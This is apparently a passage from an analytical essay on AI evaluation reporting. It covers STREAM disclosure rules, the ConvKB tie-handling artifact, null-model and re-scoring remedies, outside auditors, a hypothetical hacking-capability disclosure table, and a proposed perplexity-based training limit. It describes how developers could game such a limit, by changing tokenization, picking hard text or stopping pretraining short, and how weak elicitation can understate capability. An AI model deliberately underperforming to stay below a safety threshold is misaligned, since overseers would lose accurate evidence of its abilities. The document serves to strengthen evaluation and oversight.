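STREAM requires more detail about human baselines than about model baselines. A report with a human baseline must describe the participants' qualifications, time, resources and incentives. A report that compares against another model must justify the choice and describe the main uncertainties, but it doesn't have to say how much anyone tuned that model. A paper that copied DistMult's poor 2015 score could probably have met this requirement in two sentences. STREAM and the EU code work better for dangerous-capability tests. In those tests, the model that may get too little effort is the one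 being tested, and both standards cover its elicitation in detail.

### Why ConvKB would have passed

ConvKB's MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.164 lower when Sun and colleagues placed tied answers at random. A paper could have accurately described the higher score as "filtered MRR on FB15k-237, ranked against all entities" without disclosing how ties were handled.

Under STREAM, a report should flag scoring details, such as the tie rule, that are not obvious and could affect the results. But this requirement applies only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement. Omitting the tie rule therefore may not lower the grade, and ConvKB could have earned full marks for its description of the scoring.

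Stricter wording would not solve the problem, because people can disclose only the choices they know they have made. Many of the codebases that Berrendorf and colleagues read had no deliberate rule for handling ties, so there was none to report. The ConvE paper did state a rule, but its code did not follow it.

A null model that gives every entity the same score would have had an MRR of 1. Anyone who saw this next to ConvKB's 0.396 would have known something was wrong, even without understanding the code.

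### Artifacts and remedies

A standard can ask for written descriptions, but also for code, extra runs or outside checks. These remedies catch different artifacts.

| Artifact | Written disclosure | Code and transcripts | Null model | Simple-rule baseline | Scores under several protocols | Outside re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, if the rule fits the leak | Yes, with clean or new items | Not on the same items |
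| Clues in the answer options | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Not on the same items |
| Unnamed filter | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small sample of candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit for ties or empty answers | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a new grader |
| Refusals or timeouts left out | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Untuned rival or weak elicitation | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes, with enough effort |
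| Best of several versions | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Written disclosure works when the authors know about a protocol choice and readers know to ask about it. It can also answer simple counting questions, such as how many runs ended in a refusal.

A grader's code shows what it does, even if its authors are mistaken about it. Transcripts show when a model looked up an answer, but usually not when it remembered one. Neither code nor transcripts reveal the versions a developer tested but didn't report.

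The null model and the simple-rule baseline are easy to run, and each produces a number that readers can compare with the main result. The null model shows whether a test gives credit for doing nothing. For example, if refusals are left out of the count, an agent that refuses every task has no score, which should alert the tester. The null model can't detect the inverse relations in WN18, because exploiting them takes a simple lookup. A simple-rule baseline that performs this lookup can detect them.

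Scoring the same outputs under two protocols is more informative than only stating which protocol was used, because it measures how much the choice changes the score. A stated tie rule would have let readers know that ConvKB's score might be too high. Reporting its scores under both the optimistic and pessimistic rules would have also shown them by how much at most. Where the two scores agree, as they did for ConvE, the choice of tie rule doesn't matter.

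An outside re-run is a weaker check than it sounds, because it repeats every fault it shares with the original. Kadlec and colleagues carefully re-ran DistMult on FB15k but kept the dataset's leaked answers. Likewise, an outside tester who borrows the developer's grader also adopts the grader's default rules. A re-run is still the best remedy for a lucky score, since the luck is unlikely to repeat.

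For most tests, the most worthwhile additions to the usual description would therefore be a null model's score and a second scoring of the same outputs. A developer can publish both without revealing any test questions.

### What disclosure costs

Some test items are dangerous to publish. A detailed question about modifying a pathogen, for example, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. STREAM lets developers redact such items, or show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. If the body only confirms that it received the grading instructions, its statement offers no protection against a ConvKB-style fault. The statement would be much more useful if the body had also run a null model and inspected a sample of verdicts.

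Publishing the questions can also contaminate later tests, so developers may prefer to keep them secret and publish only the results of checks on them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that process both images and text. But secret questions make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key, so a private test needs more internal checking than a public one. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and the grader before testing. Anyone given access later could confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the scores.

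Long checklists are easy to fill in without checking anything. If all eight biology and chemistry tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* were multiple-choice with human baselines, STREAM would require 15 answers for each, plus five on interpretation that can cover all eight, for a total of 125, or fewer if the tests also share some elicitation details. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking for specifics, such as the question writers' expertise, and they say that many criteria take only a few sentences. But they also note that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret results before a release. Under that pressure, a box marked "grader validated" is easier to fill in carelessly than one that requires the null model's score.

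Giving reviewers restricted access avoids some of these problems, but readers then have to trust the reviewer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The terms allowed METR to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they can't check.

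### Auditors by December 31

These questions have become urgent because outside auditors are about to start work. On December 3, 2026, six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met with the administration to set dates for carrying it out. Each company promised to set up its own model-safety team and engage an outside auditor before the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls, such as controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

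The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the listed commitments specifies an evaluation standard or requires auditors to publish their findings.

Whether an audit catches these artifacts will depend on what the companies hire the auditors to do. An auditor might only check that a company followed its own written procedure. ConvKB would have passed such an audit, because its script ranked ties as it was written to. To catch this kind of fault, the auditor needs permission to run null models through the grader, change the grading rule, read transcripts and see the scores of unreleased versions. It should also be free, as METR was, to disclose what it was refused. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that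 outside evaluators' access produces useful results, and these permissions would be part of an answer.

There are reasons to start by checking only procedures. The companies had less than a month to hire an auditor, few firms have experience with this work, and the auditor can take on harder tests later. But a contract that covers only procedures may be hard to widen once a company is used to clean reports.

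### A limit based on perplexity

Protocol choices would matter even more if a single number decided whether a company could continue developing a model. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gives each one a probability pᵢ based on the tokens before it, then

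loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

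The formula divides by the number of tokens, and each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. In this invented example, two models predict the same 6,000-byte text equally well:

| | Longer tokens | Shorter tokens |
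|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Number of tokens | 1,300 | 1,860 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity per token | 2.72 | 2.01 |
| Loss per byte | 0.217 | 0.217 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, the company with shorter tokens would have to stop while the other could continue. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes removes this artifact. Developers would still have to agree on the text and on how to ensure that no model had trained on it.

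A limit also reverses the usual incentive, because a company close to it would want a worse score. The company could choose longer tokens or a text that its model predicts badly. It could also stop the initial training just short of the limit and improve the model by other means. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that the loss depends only on this initial training, not on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

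A null model can't detect this kind of gaming. It would predict text badly and stay well within the limit, as it should, but developers can make a capable model predict badly too. Fixing the text, counting in bytes and having an outsider re-run the test would prevent the crudest tricks, but would not reveal abilities gained through reinforcement learning. For those, developers would need the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, which would have to include capability tests, with all the protocol choices that such tests involve.

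### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure can take only a few lines. SecureBio tested a pre-release OpenAI model on the Virology Capabilities Test and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% from at least ten runs, with no refusals. It also reported that the model outscored every expert who had taken the test.

The margin still needs a label saying which variation it covers. The test has 322 questions, so a score near 52% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points if we treat the questions as a random sample of possible virology questions. The margin of 0.3 evidently covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. That smaller figure is enough for comparing two models on this test, but judging knowledge of virology in general requires the larger one.

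The disclosure below is for an invented test of hacking ability, under a policy that requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50%. It adds the checks that would have exposed the problems with ConvKB's results and the FB15k dataset.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Threat and threshold | Break-ins to company networks by a small criminal group. Threshold of 50% of tasks, registered with an outside body before testing |
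| Model | Released version, with refusals and filters removed |
| Main result | 31 of 80 tasks solved within five attempts (38.8%; 95% interval for the choice of tasks, about 28% to 49%) |
| One attempt | 96 of 400 runs succeeded (24.0%) |
| Other runs | 262 failures, 6 refusals, 30 timeouts, 6 crashes; all counted as failures |
| Most generous count | 36 of 80 (45.0%) if every refusal, timeout and crash had been a success |
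| Effort | Up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with web search and standard hacking tools; the model could see whether an attempt had worked |
| Score by token limit | 5 million: 21 of 80. 20 million: 28 of 80. 50 million: 31 of 80, still rising |
| Null models | Agent that does nothing: 0 of 80. Agent that only crashes the target: 2 of 80 at first, 0 after a correction to the grader; all runs rescored |
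| Simple-rule baseline | Public vulnerability scanner on default settings: 5 of 80 |
| Leakage check | Tasks written after training ended: 7 of 20 solved. Older tasks: 24 of 60 |
| Versions tested | Three, with 27, 33 and 31 tasks solved; the last is the released version |
| Outside check | An independent tester read 100 transcripts, ran both null models and rescored the 100 runs with its own grader. It saw every task; the company redacted the task texts from this report |
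| Conclusion | Below the threshold, but a lower bound, because the score was still rising at the highest token limit. This test alone does not rule out the capability |
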